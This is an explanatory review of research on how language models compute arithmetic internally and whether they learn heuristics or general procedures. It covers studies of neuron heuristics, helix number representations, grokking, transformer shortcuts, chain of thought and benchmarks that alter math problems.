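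One of them, neuron 12,439 in layer 24, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or when its digits fit a certain pattern. Some respond when a number is subtracted from itself, and raise the score of 0.

Two more rules of these types would be enough to single out 158. Suppose one neuron responds to results ending in 8, and another to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. So 158 gets a boost from all three neurons, and every other number from at most two. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, each only a little.

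Some neurons respond to just one of the two numbers, for example by activating when the first is even. These neurons often prepare information for later layers and do not directly raise the scores of plausible answers.

To find out how common such rules are, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compared the questions that activated a neuron most with the questions that a given rule covers. If more than 60% matched, the program labelled the neuron with that rule. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons got at least one label. The program could choose from a long list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also drew up the list from patterns that people can recognise, a limitation they acknowledge.

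### What happens when the rules are removed

Switching neurons off gives better evidence. If the labels are right, removing all the neurons for one rule should reduce accuracy more on questions the rule covers than on other questions. On average it did, with accuracy on the covered questions falling 29 points from about 95%. The model still got some of these questions right because each question matches several rules and some neurons don't respond to every question that fits their label.

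Nikankin and colleagues then listed the rules that should apply to each question and switched off the neurons whose labels best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit the question. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model relies on for a given question, and this result is the main evidence that the model uses a bag of heuristics.

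The bag of heuristics does not always give the right answer. With numbers up to 300, Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. The errors may occur because the matching neurons don't boost the right answer enough in total. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the total boost was smaller for the incorrect ones, even though they had more matching neurons on average. This explanation is tentative because the difference in boost was small.

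The researchers looked for circuits only in correct answers. The two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, got only 4% and 9% of subtractions right, so the evidence on their subtraction circuits covers a small part of their behaviour.

Pythia's developers also published copies of the model saved during training, which let researchers see when the rules appeared. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, so the researchers found no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The model could still have used a different method before step 23,000.

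### Addition by turning dials

Three months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined some of the same models and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers with an algorithm.

You can find the last digit of 36 + 59 on a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9. The pointer starts at 6, moves forward nine marks, passes 0 and stops at 5. On a dial with a hundred marks, it would start at 36, move forward 59 marks and stop at 95.

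Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers in roughly this way, with dials of 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks and a straight line for overall size. The model's list for a number *a* contains a mixture of *a* itself and, for each dial size *T*, the values cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), which give the pointer's position. They call this a generalised helix, because a point that circles as it moves along a line traces a helix. Describing a number takes nine quantities, two for each of the four dials plus *a* itself.

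Adding two numbers on a dial means adding their angles. The Clock algorithm does this with a standard identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the new position from the two old ones. Researchers studying grokking (a delayed jump from memorising to generalising) had earlier proposed that tiny networks use this method to add numbers on a single dial.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

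The evidence comes from a variation on activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a question with the wrong first number, then replaced the list at that number with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's own list. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no meaningful effect. The formula therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses when it adds. It did less well for some other operations. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, for example, the formula raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the model's own list, so the model may also represent numbers in ways that the helix misses.

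Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the models represent the two numbers being added as helices and then form a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation in between, which is the most important step. They suspect that the models use trigonometric identities like the one above, and they accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that the models combine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer than in the other two.

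### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* describes another method, which Anthropic's researchers used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They built a replacement model, in which components that are easier to interpret stand in for the neurons and learn to approximate what they do. Each component contains features, which respond to recognisable properties of the text. The researchers then graphed which features influence which others.

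The graph for 36 + 59 shows the two paths in more detail. On the path that estimates the total, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On the path for the last digit, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a 6 and a 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The numbers nearest to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Claude does not need to carry the 1 as long as its estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

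The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, but Claude also uses it in situations that look nothing like "36 + 59 =". For example, the feature is active when Claude is about to write the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

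The researchers also checked whether Claude adds differently in the conversation where it claimed to have carried the 1, and found that it used the same features. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights.

These graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. Changing features in Claude itself and observing the effect, as in the *Polymer* example, is a more direct test.

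### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same thing at two levels. Suppose a neuron's activation rises and falls in a wave as the sum increases, peaking at 5, 15, 25 and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron measures the sum's position on the ten-mark dial, while Nikankin and colleagues would label it with the rule "the sum ends in 5", and both descriptions would be correct. Similarly, a wave that repeats every two numbers is a rule about odd and even, and a single broad peak on the hundred-mark dial looks like a rule about a range.

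The neurons in GPT-J fit this reading fairly well. Kantamneni and Tegmark broke down the inputs to its most important neurons into waves and found that the most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with formulas made from such waves preserved about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted that wave-like features play a role in how models add, but regarded them as part of a more complex mechanism.

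The dials also help explain how neurons in the bag of heuristics get the information they need. A neuron can't respond to results between 150 and 180 unless it receives information about how the two numbers compare. If the model stores each number's size and its position on several dials, a neuron can combine these to detect a range or a last digit.

The main disagreement is over how GPT-J combines the angles for two numbers, a step that nobody has isolated. If one uniform operation does this for every pair, the model has something close to an algorithm for two-digit sums. If thousands of neurons each handle some of the pairs, the description in terms of angles only summarises their combined effect. The two possibilities would differ most on a number that the model has rarely seen in sums. A uniform operation should work as soon as the model represents the number with the right angles, but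 a collection of separate rules might not cover it.

On either account, none of these models adds as reliably as an exact algorithm would. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when both numbers were below 100, but only 23% when Nikankin and colleagues tested it with numbers up to 300. Unlike the first test, the second gave no instructions with the question, so the larger numbers may not explain the whole drop. The errors also don't rule out the Clock algorithm, because a model could carry it out imprecisely.

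### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A model with a single method for subtraction should use that method whether the question is "226 − 68 =", a story about apples or a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. The models' accuracy depended on the format. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, got 21% of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as Python code.

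For each format, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer and looked for those near the top of all three lists. The overlap was greatest when they counted only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, which suggests a small shared core. Averaging out the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format, while averaging out the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers, together with the attention heads and all the earlier layers, preserved nearly all the performance.

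Naganna and colleagues then took questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly in one format but wrongly when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because each format has its own circuit.

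That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not show what caused the failure. The copied neurons are in the later layers, and part of their function is to raise the score of the answer, so copying them from a successful attempt may amount to copying the answer itself. The neurons could have been in the wrong state because the model misread the question much earlier.

The neurons shared across formats often changed roles, at least partly, from one format to another. Using the labels from the bag-of-heuristics study, Naganna and colleagues found that only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance, so many neurons seem to keep some of their rules and gain or lose others.

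This weakens the argument that heuristics must be tied to the wording of a question. But it is not evidence for an algorithm over heuristics, because different formats can share a bag of heuristics as easily as a procedure.

### A value can be present without being used

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows that a probe can read an algorithm's intermediate results from a network even if the model doesn't use them to calculate its answer. Researchers often cite such results as evidence that a model has the algorithm, but the results alone don't establish this.

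They trained small ten-layer transformers to take a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, and produce the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The obvious algorithm is to calculate B^D, divide *N* by it, round down and take the remainder on division by *B*. Three separately trained networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of *N* and *B* not in the training data.

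The token for *D* comes after those for *N* and *B*, so its list can include information about all three. From that list, a probe could predict two intermediate results of the step-by-step algorithm. It predicted B^D perfectly and *N* divided by B^D almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). But a probe could also recover much of this information from the networks before any training, so these predictions are not strong evidence that the networks learned the algorithm.

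Darade and Thorat then tested what the network uses. As it answered one question, they replaced the information it takes from the *D* token to form its answer with the corresponding information from another question. If the network took the result of the division from there, a different *N* or *B* in the other question should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only *D* differed, the network gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The list at the *D* token contained the result of the division, but the network took only the position from it.

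The rest of the circuit is consistent with this, since information about *N*, *B* and *D* travels to the output mostly along separate routes and comes together late. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens after that, and they don't rule out that the network performs the division at that stage. They claim only that the network doesn't form its answer from the result that a probe can read at the *D* token.

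A claim that a model has an algorithm therefore needs evidence that each intermediate result affects the next step. The two main studies of addition and subtraction provide part of this evidence. Nikankin and colleagues used probes only to find the right layers, then switched neurons off and showed that the answers depended on those neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices influence the answer, which a probe could not establish, but the link between the two input helices and the helix for the sum has yet to be established.

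### From one sum to a proof

All of these experiments study very short calculations. The answer is one token, or two in Darade and Thorat's case, and the model writes no chain of thought first. Most of the models are small by current standards, and several had no training beyond predicting text. A frontier model that writes a proof produces thousands of tokens, each of which can depend on everything before it, and it may have had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics. It has to choose an approach, keep track of what it has shown and notice when an argument fails, and a circuit for adding 6 and 9 explains very little about how it does these things.

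Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude calculates (4 + 5) × 3. They found that its features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. When the text shows that a multiplication follows, these features also pass the 9 to later features that lead to 27. Claude can therefore use one result to calculate another within a single pass, though this example involves only two operations.

Naganna and colleagues leave algebra and multi-step problems to future work, and Nikankin and colleagues wrote only that their finding "could apply to additional reasoning tasks". As of October 2026, there seems to be no published circuit study of a frontier model working through a multi-step mathematical argument. The claim that AI systems prove theorems with a bag of heuristics therefore rests on an analogy with arithmetic, as does the claim that the Clock algorithm is evidence that they have learned a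 general procedure for proofs.

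## Why does training produce heuristics in some cases and a procedure in others?

Training rewards any method that predicts correctly, whether it is a heuristic or a procedure. Which one a network learns depends partly on how many different examples it is trained on, whether training penalises large weights, and how many successive steps it can compute before answering. Researchers have mostly studied these influences in small networks that learn a single task.

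### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic. The models got every training example right but kept failing on new examples for a long time, then rather suddenly got those right too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the internals of such a network to find out what had changed.

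The task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network, a single-layer transformer, trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times, and then rose to nearly 100%.

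The finished network adds with the Clock algorithm. Each dial has 113 marks, and its pointer moves *k* marks for each unit, with *k* differing between dials. The number *a* has the angle *wa*, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it as cos(wa) and sin(wa). From these values for *a* and *b*, its attention heads and neurons compute cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment because the pointer comes round again. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

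With a single dial, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1. If the pointer moves 14 marks per unit, an answer that is off by 8 lands 112 marks from the right answer, one mark short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. On a dial that moves 35 marks per unit, the same wrong answer is almost half a turn away and scores −0.990. The network in the main experiment used five dials, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

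Nobody has isolated the step in GPT-J that turns two angles into the angle of their sum, but Nanda and colleagues could observe it in their much smaller network. Their evidence that the network learned an algorithm is about as strong as such evidence gets. The output layer reads the neurons' activity along ten directions, two for each of five frequencies, and the activity along each direction closely matched the wave predicted for a + b. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better.

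The researchers used the same tools to find when the algorithm appeared. At intervals during training, they removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had trained on. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network did not depend on the frequencies, so it was memorising. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to depend on them as the algorithm formed, but it still failed on new pairs because the memorised answers added noise to the output. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the memorised part faded.

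### What tips the balance

The memorised part faded because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so that only weights that keep improving the predictions stay large. Nanda and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a proven result, that memorising more examples takes more weight, while the algorithm needs the same amount for any number of examples. With enough examples, the algorithm needs less weight than memorising to get them all right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea by treating the two solutions as competing circuits.

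The experiments fit this intuition fairly well. Without weight decay or some other method of discouraging complicated solutions, the network never generalised, and the algorithm didn't seem to form. The outcome also depended on the share of pairs used in training. With 10% or 20% of them, the network memorised and was still failing on new pairs after 40,000 passes. With 30% to 50%, it generalised after a delay, and with 60% or more, it generalised without a delay.

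When the researchers replaced 113 with 53, there were so few pairs to memorise that the network generalised only after they made the weight decay five times stronger. But the number of examples does not alone determine whether a network generalises. With 401 in place of 113, a network trained on 10% of the pairs (about 16,000) never generalised, although a quarter as many were enough in the main experiment.

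Networks that generalise on modular addition don't all do it in the same way. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the dial algorithm in every one of their networks that was trained with weight decay and generalised. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

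Researchers can also easily overlook a procedure that a network has learned. Earlier studies concluded that networks multiply modulo a prime with a different and less interpretable method than they use to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the studies reached this conclusion because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition, and that the right tool shows the networks using the same method to add exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3^3 and 4 is 3^4. Adding the exponents gives 3^7, which leaves the same remainder as 3^1, or 3. Multiplying directly gives 24, which also leaves 3. Failing to find an algorithm in a large model is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

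The algorithm for modular addition generalises only within the 113 numbers the network was trained on, because each number is a separate token whose angles the network has to learn from examples. Nanda and colleagues also point out that analysing this single circuit took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use many circuits at once.

Grokking may be rare in language models. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on fresh five-digit sums at every step, the same sum hardly ever appeared twice, and there was no delay between success on training sums and success on new ones. The delay appeared when they limited the training set to 700 sums. Much of a language model's training text is repeated only a few times, which is closer to training on fresh sums. Rare grokking also fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Pythia accumulated rules for arithmetic gradually and no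 other method replaced them later.

### Why some procedures need fewer examples

The number of examples needed depends on the procedure. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) studied a transformer that read the digits of a number between 1 and 200,000 and had to write the digits of the next number in the Collatz sequence. An even number is followed by its half, and an odd number *n* by 3*n* + 1. The experiments kept this rule fixed but varied the base in which the numbers were written.

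To compute 3n + 1 by hand, you start at the last digit with a carry of 1, triple each digit, add the carry, and pass a new carry to the left. In base 6, the new carry depends only on the current digit. Three times any digit is either a multiple of 6 or 3 more than a multiple of 6, so adding a carry of 0, 1 or 2 never reaches the next multiple. In base 8, the new carry can also depend on the incoming carry. For example, three times 5 is 15, which passes on a carry of 1, but adding an incoming carry of 1 gives 16, which passes on a carry of 2.

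As a result, changing the last digit of the input in base 8 can change every digit of the output. For example, 169 and 173 are written as 251 and 255 in base 8, and the rule turns them into 774 and 1010. In base 6, the same two numbers are 441 and 445, and the results are 2204 and 2224, which differ in one digit.

As Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training, bases like 6 needed fewer examples. The transformer reached 90% accuracy on new numbers after training on about 400 different numbers in base 6, but needed about 6,000 in base 8. Four hundred numbers are only 0.2% of the range, so the network was not relying on stored answers. Under the rule 5n + 1 instead, the easy bases were multiples of 5, as the explanation based on carries implies.

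With enough examples, networks reached full accuracy in every base, and they generalised at about the time they had learned the training set. The long delay before generalising appeared only when there were too few examples. In bases 8 and 16, networks trained on slightly fewer examples than they needed made more mistakes when a carry could travel through more digits. They seem to have learned a method that works when carries don't travel far, similar to the shortcut that Gemma and Mistral appear to use for ordinary sums.

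During the delay, the base-8 network slowly built up useful combinations of digits, which could make up for having fewer training examples. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the part of the trained network that reads the input and trained a new output part on only 1,000 numbers. The combined network reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% when the frozen part had random weights. All the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could handle longer ones.

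### The pull towards shortcuts

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can compute in one pass. Many procedures need more steps for longer inputs. For example, you can find whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s (its parity) by reading from left to right and switching your answer at every 1. For a string of 1,000 digits, this takes 1,000 steps, far more than a transformer has layers.

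Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked what a transformer does instead. They considered all finite automata, which are processes that, like parity, move between a finite number of states as they read each symbol. They define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input.

They proved that there is always a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length. The shortcut combines instructions before applying them. In the parity problem, each 1 means "change the answer" and each 0 means "leave it". Two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one. For example, two changes cancel out, which is the same as "leave it". Combining all neighbouring pairs at the same time reduces 1,000 instructions to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds to one.

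For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention counts all the 1s at once and the neurons turn the count into "odd" or "even". For other automata, the smallest of which has 60 states, Liu and colleagues proved that no shortcut of fixed depth and reasonable size exists for long inputs unless two classes of problems in complexity theory, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. Most experts expect them to differ.

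These theorems describe what transformers, large or small, can represent in a single pass, but training may not find those solutions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. There are far too many of these strings to memorise. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% of the states right on new strings, although many individual runs did much worse.

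Counting the 1s and then checking whether the total is odd is a correct procedure, not a heuristic. Its weak point is the check, because in the solution that Liu and colleagues constructed, the neurons have no general way to tell odd from even, so the network must memorise the answer for each count. If a network trains on random strings of 40 binary digits, half of them 1s on average, the count is nearly always between 10 and 30, and a string with five or fewer 1s turns up about once in 1.4 million.

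The trained networks failed roughly as this suggests. Their accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from half, and sharply on strings longer than 40 digits. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, made no mistakes on the same tests. Liu and colleagues did not trace the parity circuit. Accuracy was also lower on small counts than on large ones, which the counting explanation doesn't predict without a further assumption. But the experiment shows how a network can learn most of a general procedure and still fail on unfamiliar inputs because one step is a memorised table.

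### Writing the steps down

A model can get around the limit on depth by writing out a chain of thought. For the string 10110, for example, it can write the parity so far after each digit, giving 11011. Each step depends only on the last value written and the next digit, so a table with four entries covers every case. The model never has to count the 1s, so it can't fail because a count is unfamiliar.

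A model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so Liu and colleagues describe it as a recurrent network in which the fixed-depth transformer performs one step and the text stores the state. When they trained transformers to write out the intermediate states and made attention favour recent tokens, the models were perfect on all the unusual strings, including the longer ones.

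That result depended on training the model on the right intermediate steps and steering its attention to the right place. Chain of thought makes a long procedure possible, but the steps a model learns may still fail on problems longer than those it trained on. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, using chains of small calculations modulo 23. One problem might set *u* to 20, *v* to 2 and *w* to 6, define *x* as *u* + *v* and *y* as *v* + *w*, and then ask for *x* times *y*. The product is 22 × 8 = 176, so the answer is 15, the remainder after dividing by 23.

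The models trained on problems with up to 32 values and were tested on problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right. Models trained with standard chain of thought did well on problems up to slightly larger than those in training, but their accuracy fell rapidly as the problems grew larger still.

### Designs that repeat a step

Altabaa and colleagues got perfect results on problems several times larger than those in training by changing their network's design. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems, so it can't learn a separate trick for each depth. They also trained its internal states on the intermediate results, forced those states into a fixed set of discrete values so that small errors would not build up, and trained the network to correct its own mistakes.

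*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with only 280 adjustable weights that evaluates logical expressions. In each pass, it evaluates the innermost brackets and replaces them with their values, and the next pass works on the result. In ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass replaces both inner brackets with 1, and the second reduces (1 AND 1) to 1. An expression nested 50 levels deep takes 50 passes.

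Ito and colleagues set this network's weights by hand and proved that it gives the right answer for every fully bracketed expression, however deep. They also trained it from random weights on expressions only one or two levels deep. Training produced a similarly interpretable pattern of weights, and the network made no mistakes on deeper expressions. The proof covers only the hand-set network for logic, and the evidence for training and for other tasks, such as modular arithmetic, comes from experiments.

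In both designs, the researchers supplied much of the procedure. Ito and colleagues built in machinery that tracks bracket depth and finds the deepest brackets, so the network has to learn only which symbols to count and what to do inside a single bracket. Altabaa and colleagues gave their network the intermediate results. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can learn a step that works at any depth when something else makes the step repeat, but not that an ordinary language model would discover the repetition by itself.

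### Half a procedure

In a harder Collatz task, the network has to learn the repetition itself. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to predict a distant successor of an odd number in the sequence. They used a version of the rule in which an odd number *u* becomes (3u + 1)/2. From 7, for instance, the sequence rises to 11, 17 and 26, and halving 26 gives 13. A program for this needs one loop for the upward steps and another for the halvings, and it has to determine how many times to repeat each.

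The number of upward steps equals the number of 1s at the end of the starting number's binary form. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, so there are three upward steps. The number 19 is 10011, so there are two, to 29 and then 44.

The best models, which read and wrote numbers in base 24 or 32, were right 99.7% of the time. Accuracy was 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. But all the models learned in the same way, mastering one class of inputs after another. A class consists of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some power of 2. A model was almost perfect on the classes it had learned and right less than 1% of the time on all other inputs. The classes correspond to loop lengths, and the models learned short loops before long ones.

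A bag of heuristics would probably have given many more partial successes on the unlearned classes. The models did the arithmetic correctly for each loop length they knew, but had not learned a general rule for how many times to repeat the loop, which Charton and Narayanan conclude is the difficult part. Unlike in the one-step task, more data didn't overcome the models' weakness in some bases, even after hundreds of millions of training examples.

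### Learning skills in order of frequency

The order in which these models learned is unsurprising, because each extra upward step halves the share of odd numbers that need it. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that neural networks learn much of what they know in a similar order. They assume that a task such as predicting text consists of separate skills, each of which a network has either learned or not. In their model, some skills are useful much more often than others, and a network learns the most useful ones first.

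They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. With skills ranked from most to least used, the chance that a random example needs the skill of rank *k* is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Once the network has learned the first *n* skills, the uncovered share of examples is the sum of these chances over all ranks above *n*. That sum is approximately proportional to the integral of x^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which is n^−α/α, so the uncovered share falls approximately as n^−α.

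If α is 0.5, learning a hundred times as many skills reduces the uncovered share to a tenth of what it was. In the model, a network learns a skill once it has seen some minimum number of examples of it. A skill a hundred times further down the list appears a thousandth as often, so learning it takes a thousand times as much data.

| Skills learned | Uncovered share of examples | Known share of the first million skills | Relative amount of data |
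|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

On a test where each skill comes up as often as it did in training, this learner's score rises steadily, from 92% to 99.2% and then 99.92%. But when it scores 99.2%, it still lacks 990,000 of the first million skills, and it would fail every problem on a test that used only the missing skills. If research problems require rare techniques more often than olympiad problems do, the same solver will have stored a smaller share of the techniques needed for research (*c* in the earlier toy model).

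Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 separate parity problems, some much more common than others, to check that this can happen. The networks learned each problem quite abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, while their average error fell smoothly along a power law. The data was built to satisfy the paper's assumptions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not that language has the same structure.

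Their evidence from language models is weaker, and they call it tentative. In six Pythia models of increasing size, the average prediction error fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.083, so halving the error takes roughly 4,000 times as many weights. For some words, the error dropped abruptly at a particular model size, as the theory predicts when predicting a word depends on one skill. For most words, the error fell at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if predicting each word depends on several skills. That explanation is harder to test.

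The theory doesn't distinguish between heuristics and procedures, because a skill can be a fact, a rule or a whole algorithm. It also assumes that skills are separate, so that knowing some doesn't make others easier to learn. A general method for deriving techniques would violate that assumption. It would be useful on so many problems that a network might learn it early, if it could learn it as a single skill. Rare techniques would then no longer need thousands of examples each.

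Developers can also change how often a technique appears in the training data. A technique that is rare in ordinary text can be common in a collection of problems made for training, such as the problems AlphaProof trained on. A model trained on such a collection could use many techniques that are rare in the published literature without having learned how to derive any of them.

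## What happens when familiar problems are altered or made harder step by step?

Few people outside the companies that train large models know which techniques are in the training data, so it is hard to say in advance which problems are new to a model. So researchers often take a problem the model can already solve, change it in one controlled way, and check whether the model can still solve it.

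One way to alter a problem is to change surface details, such as the names and numbers in a word problem, but keep the solution method the same. A model that has only stored the answer will fail, and so will one whose rules depend on particular numbers or phrases. But success is only weak evidence that the model has a general procedure, because a heuristic that works on every problem of that type will also succeed.

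The opposite approach is to edit a few words so that the problem looks much the same but the old solution no longer works. A heuristic based on the problem's appearance will then lead to the wrong move. But the edited problem may also be harder for any solver, so researchers have to read the wrong answers to find out what caused them.

Researchers can also keep a problem's rules fixed and increase one measure of difficulty, such as the number of discs in a puzzle. A model that has learned a general procedure should keep succeeding, while one that relies on heuristics fitted to small cases should not. However, a model using a sound procedure may also fail on longer problems, because it has more chances to make a mistake and the full answer may be longer than it can write.

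The main tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Later systems have far surpassed them, so the scores no longer show what current systems can do, but the models' errors are still useful evidence about what training produces.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test.

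The best and worst scores across versions differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce gaps of this size. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

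Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered version, possibly because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The originals may also have been slightly easier, which would have raised every model's score because all were tested on the same 100. However, the researchers chose the new numbers from similar ranges. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

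The researchers also added a clause that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer. For instance, a question about how many apples a family picked might mention that five were small. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and models still performed poorly when the prompt included several worked examples of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems had contained only necessary information. If so, using every number in the question would have been a reliable heuristic in training, but it fails when a question contains an irrelevant number.

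### Small edits that change the solution

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, compared both kinds of edit on the same problems. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection based on American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing the text as little as possible. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one, which needs a deeper idea. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised answer.

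| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple versions revealed one clear case of memorisation. Huang and colleagues took problems from both the public training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, got 32% of the training-set problems right in their original form but only 7% after a simple edit. On the test-set problems, it got 5% right in their original form and 8% after the edit. The strongest models showed no such pattern, so they had not merely stored the answers.

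All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. One of the original problems asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must also present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

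Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in ten of twenty attempts, so it could solve the problem. But in about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and gave the answer to the familiar problem, 1/12.

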